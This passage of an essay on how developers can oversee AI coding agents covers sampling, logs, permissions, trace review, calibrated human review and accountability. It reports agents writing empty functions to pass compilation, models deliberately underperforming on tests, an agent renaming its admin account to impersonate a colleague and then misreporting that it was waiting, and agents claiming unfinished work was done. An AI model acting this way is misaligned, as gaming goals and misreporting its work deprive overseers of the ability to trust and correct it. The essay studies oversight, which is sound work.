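| Notice and stop a failure | Almost none | 9 | A few customers pay twice |

The same developer with the same agents can truthfully say that she can supervise two, five or nine, depending on the standard of supervision she applies. Which standard is good enough depends on how much damage a fault can do before somebody stops it. A shop can refund customers if a faulty change charges them twice, but if the change sends their card numbers to a stranger, an alarm afterwards comes too late to prevent the harm.

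### Work that a superior can't watch

Managers have long had subordinates whose work they couldn't watch. William Ouchi argued in the 1970s that organizations can control either behavior or output. To control behavior, a manager has to know which actions lead to good results and see whether people take them. To control output, she needs a good measure of the results. Where neither kind of control is possible, as in a research laboratory, Ouchi thought the organization had to rely on people who share its values.

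The management scholar Kathleen Eisenhardt connected this choice to the principal-agent problem in economics. A principal delegates work to an agent (here meaning any subordinate) whose interests differ from hers and who knows more than she does about what he is doing. For example, an employer can't tell how hard a traveling salesman works. She can pay for closer supervision, which controls his behavior, or pay him a commission, which rewards output. But a commission shifts more of the risk to him, since a bad season cuts his income however hard he works.

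A developer likewise lacks information about a coding agent, because it takes many steps she never sees. It is less clear that their interests conflict. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they cite experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests. The more ordinary problem is that an agent can meet the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose, as Jarred Sumner's agents did when they wrote empty functions to make the code compile. Salesmen on commission do something similar when they sell products that customers will soon return.

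Most of the usual incentives don't work on agents. An agent doesn't need money, so a bonus gives it no reason to take more care. The developer can replace it with another model, which may well help, but only because the new model is better at the job.

Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking agents' reputations through shared records of their past work, and expect an agent to behave reliably because a bad record would reduce its future earnings. That incentive could work on the company that makes the agent, since it stands to lose customers. For the developer, the record is mainly useful for predicting how the agent will perform, but the predictions won't always be good, since two hundred successful library updates are weak evidence that an agent can handle payments. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that an agent could improve its record by accepting only easy tasks.

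Sampling estimates the error rate of an agent's work as well as it does a person's, but it doesn't make the agent more careful. Clerks who know an auditor will check a few invoices have a reason to be careful with all of them, because they don't know which ones he will pick. If a developer reads 60 changes chosen at random and finds no serious fault, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all such changes have one. (If 5% did, the chance of 60 good ones in a row would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%.) This assumes that she recognizes a fault when she sees it, and she has to start again when the model changes. Sampling also doesn't catch faults in the changes she didn't read, so she should still read every payment change and sample only the less risky work.

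### Logs, tests and permissions

Logs, tests and permissions work better with agents than with people. Coding agents routinely leave a record of every command they run, a level of monitoring few employees would accept.

A log can reveal damage that the result doesn't show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who checked only the outcome would see that the agent had copied nothing, and might restart it without learning from the log that it had renamed its account.

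Tomašev and colleagues recommend monitoring the process as well as the outcome when a task is long or critical. But in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of developers reported logging or auditing their agents' actions. The commands in a log are better evidence than the agent's explanations, which don't always match how the model reached its decision.

Tests control output, and running them on every change takes little effort. Permissions control behavior without anyone watching. An employee with a company credit card can overspend and face the consequences later, whereas an agent without access to the live payment system can't charge anyone, as long as the restriction holds. For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to last only as long as the task. When an agent hands work to a subagent, they also want it to pass on only the permissions the subagent needs.

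Permissions limit an agent less when it can ask for more and the developer approves without looking. In the survey, 63% of developers required approval or warnings before risky actions, yet 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This was nearly as common among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code (61%) as among the rest (67%). Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The association remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

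Approving a familiar request quickly can be sensible, and the evidence about developers' habits here is self-reported. But a developer who approves every request is still interrupted and has no real control over what the agent does. She would do better to allow harmless actions automatically, forbid a few outright, and review the rest.

### Instructions that nobody questions

Tomašev and colleagues borrow several ideas from research on human organizations, including the *authority gradient*, an aviation term for a gap in rank or experience so large that people stop communicating properly. A junior pilot may not dare to correct the captain, and the captain may overestimate what the junior pilot knows. In the payment example, an experienced engineer would probably have asked what happens if the first payment went through, but an agent that tends to agree with its user may just do as it was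 told. The developer can reduce this risk by asking, before the work starts, "How could this charge a customer the wrong amount?"

A subordinate's *zone of indifference* is the range of instructions he carries out without thinking about them. Suppose a developer tells an orchestrator to remove unused code. The orchestrator passes the instruction to a subagent, which deletes a function that runs only once a year, at tax time. Nothing forbade the deletion, and neither agent asked about it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question requests that are permitted but ambiguous. They warn that people can also become indifferent and accept whatever the system suggests, especially if it asks them to confirm things too often.

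*Trust calibration* requires judging an agent separately on each kind of work. If an agent has made 50 faultless changes to a website's text but got 4 of 10 billing changes wrong, its overall success rate of 93% understates its reliability on text and overstates it on billing. The agent's own reports aren't a reliable substitute for these judgments, since 41% of the developers surveyed often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

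For *verifiability*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest splitting a task until somebody can check each part. "Make payments more reliable" is too vague to test, but a program can check "Never take two payments for the same order", and that check would have caught the double charge.

*Reversibility* depends on whether the code's effects can be undone, not only on whether the developer can restore the old version. She can fix a bad email template in seconds, but she can't recall the 40,000 emails already sent. The double charge is partly reversible, because a refund returns the payment but not the overdraft fee the customer's bank may have charged. Tomašev and colleagues would let an agent retry on its own after a reversible failure, but would have it stop or call a person when a critical step can't be undone.

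### Finding errors in a trace or summary

A supervisor who didn't watch an agent work often has to judge the work from a summary or a *trace*, the record of the agent's steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web rather than a coding agent.

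In the first study, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common fault was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. This happened to six people, and only three noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked to the evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. Participants often said they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable. The payment change would look reasonable too, because trying again after ten seconds is a good plan and the fault is in how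 the agent carried it out.

For the last study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the trace and compared this display with the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary trace | Improved display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

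The counts in the second row are calculated from the study's published averages. The better display helped people find errors faster, but they missed just as many and felt more confident in their wrong judgments. One likely reason is that the researchers built the summaries from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the summary showed a green check mark beside it.

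With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Unlike these participants, developers can run the code. But a developer who reads only her agent's summary of the payment change has the same problem, because "Retries are safe" would look just as convincing if it were false.

The trace may still contain the evidence the supervisor needs. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one run, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. The errors typically started about a fifth of the way through, so an attentive supervisor could have saved much of the remaining work.

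How often a person would have caught these errors is much less certain. In the study, a language model classified 33% of them as errors that human review could have caught, compared with 74% for an independent AI judge. No human checked these classifications, and nobody reran the tasks with a reviewer in place. The study also looked only at failed runs. If successful runs contain as many apparent contradictions, a supervisor who follows up each one will spend most of her time on false alarms.

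### How much review a target requires

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated how much human review an AI system needs to reach a set reliability. Their cases were audits of patient records. A typical question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed kidney damage within 48 hours of a CT scan. Sixteen systems each judged 750 cases and stated how confident they were. The rule was to accept a verdict above some level of confidence and send the rest to a clinician, which gives:

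reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × success rate of human review

The researchers chose each system's confidence level on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if a cautious lower estimate of its reliability, not just the average, reached the target. They assumed that human review succeeds 90% of the time but didn't measure its success rate.

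These are some of the results for a target of 76%:

| System | Accuracy without review | Share of cases a person must review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review because its stated confidence is less useful for predicting which verdicts are wrong. Gemini-3.1-Pro's stated confidence took only five values, and only sending every case to a clinician met the target.

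The share of cases that need human review limits how many agents one person can supervise. Suppose each review takes a tenth of the time that an agent spends on a task, and the person does nothing but review. She could then supervise about 34 agents that run on Sonnet 5, but only 26 that run on GPT-5.4. Raising the target from 76% to 85% would reduce that to 11 at most, because every system in the study would then need a person to review over 90% of its cases.

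Even 85% would be far too low for a payment system, and reviewing only the doubtful cases misses silent errors, the wrong verdicts that the system gave with confidence. By the study's formula, about 16% of the Sonnet 5 verdicts that nobody reviewed were wrong. A coding agent could also state its confidence in each change, but its developer would have to check whether that confidence predicted faults before she used it to decide which changes to leave unreviewed.

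Whether a model meets the target also depends on how accurate human reviewers are assumed to be. GPT-5.4 would meet it only if reviewers got at least 80.5% of their cases right, while Sonnet 5 would need them to get at least 67.7% right. The participants who judged the web agent's answers were right 73% to 77% of the time. Reviewers that accurate would leave GPT-5.4 below the target, though clinicians reviewing medical records might do much better.

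### Why a person still answers

When customers pay twice, somebody has to explain what happened, arrange the refunds and make sure it doesn't happen again. An agent can draft the explanation, but it can't compensate anyone, and it has no authority over how the company releases software. A named person can have that authority, and she has a job and a reputation to lose, so she responds to incentives that don't work on the agent.

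If nobody is named as responsible for an agent's work, everyone involved can blame someone else. The developer never saw the faulty line, the colleague who approved it relied on the tests, and the subagent followed its orchestrator's brief. Tomašev and colleagues warn of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains of delegation, and doubt that a user can reasonably be expected to audit every subagent. They propose fixed points in the chain where an agent must either accept liability for everything below it or stop and ask a person for new authority. Since an agent has no money, its maker or an insurer would have to cover any liability it accepted.

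The main objection to naming a person as responsible is that she may take the blame for a fault she had no real chance of catching. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human nearest to an automated system can similarly take the blame, which protects the system and the company that built it.

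In the survey, half of developers said they sometimes approved code they only partly understood because rewriting it would have taken too long, and 46% feared being blamed for code that they didn't fully understand or that no longer felt like their own. Those who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were slightly more likely to approve code they only partly understood. One developer complained that the AI made more work than it saved, and added, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it."

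### Managers also answer for work they never read

One reply is that managers have always answered for work they never read. A bank branch manager answers for the branch's cash, although she doesn't count every drawer herself.

A branch manager answers mainly for how her branch works. Few people would blame her if a cashier miscounted a single banknote, but they would if nobody ever counted the drawers at closing time, because she could have required it. It is fair to hold her responsible for work she hasn't seen because she has a say in who does it, how much they take on and what checks they follow.

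Two developers can approve the same faulty payment change and deserve different amounts of blame. Suppose the first chose to run nine agents, skipped testing for missing replies and set up no alarm. She never saw the fault because of her own decisions, so she should answer for it as a manager would. The second works for a company that expects her to merge 40 changes a day, which leaves her 12 minutes for each. She has no way to test payments safely and isn't allowed to delay a release. A branch manager with so little control would have a good excuse, and so does she. Most of the blame belongs to whoever set the target and refused her the tools.

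The comparison with a manager is also weak because an agent can't share responsibility for its work. A cashier who ignores the rules can lose his job, so he shares the responsibility with his manager. The developer bears all of it unless her company or the agent's maker accepts part, even though she has fewer people to warn her than a manager does.

A company can assign responsibility more fairly by deciding in advance what a developer's approval of an agent's change means. It could mean that she understood the change, that the change passed certain tests, or that she can reverse it within minutes. If it means only that she can reverse the change, and she does so as soon as the alarm sounds, she has done what she promised. If the change made a payment system charge customers twice before she reversed it, whoever decided that this standard was good enough for that system should answer for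 the double charges.
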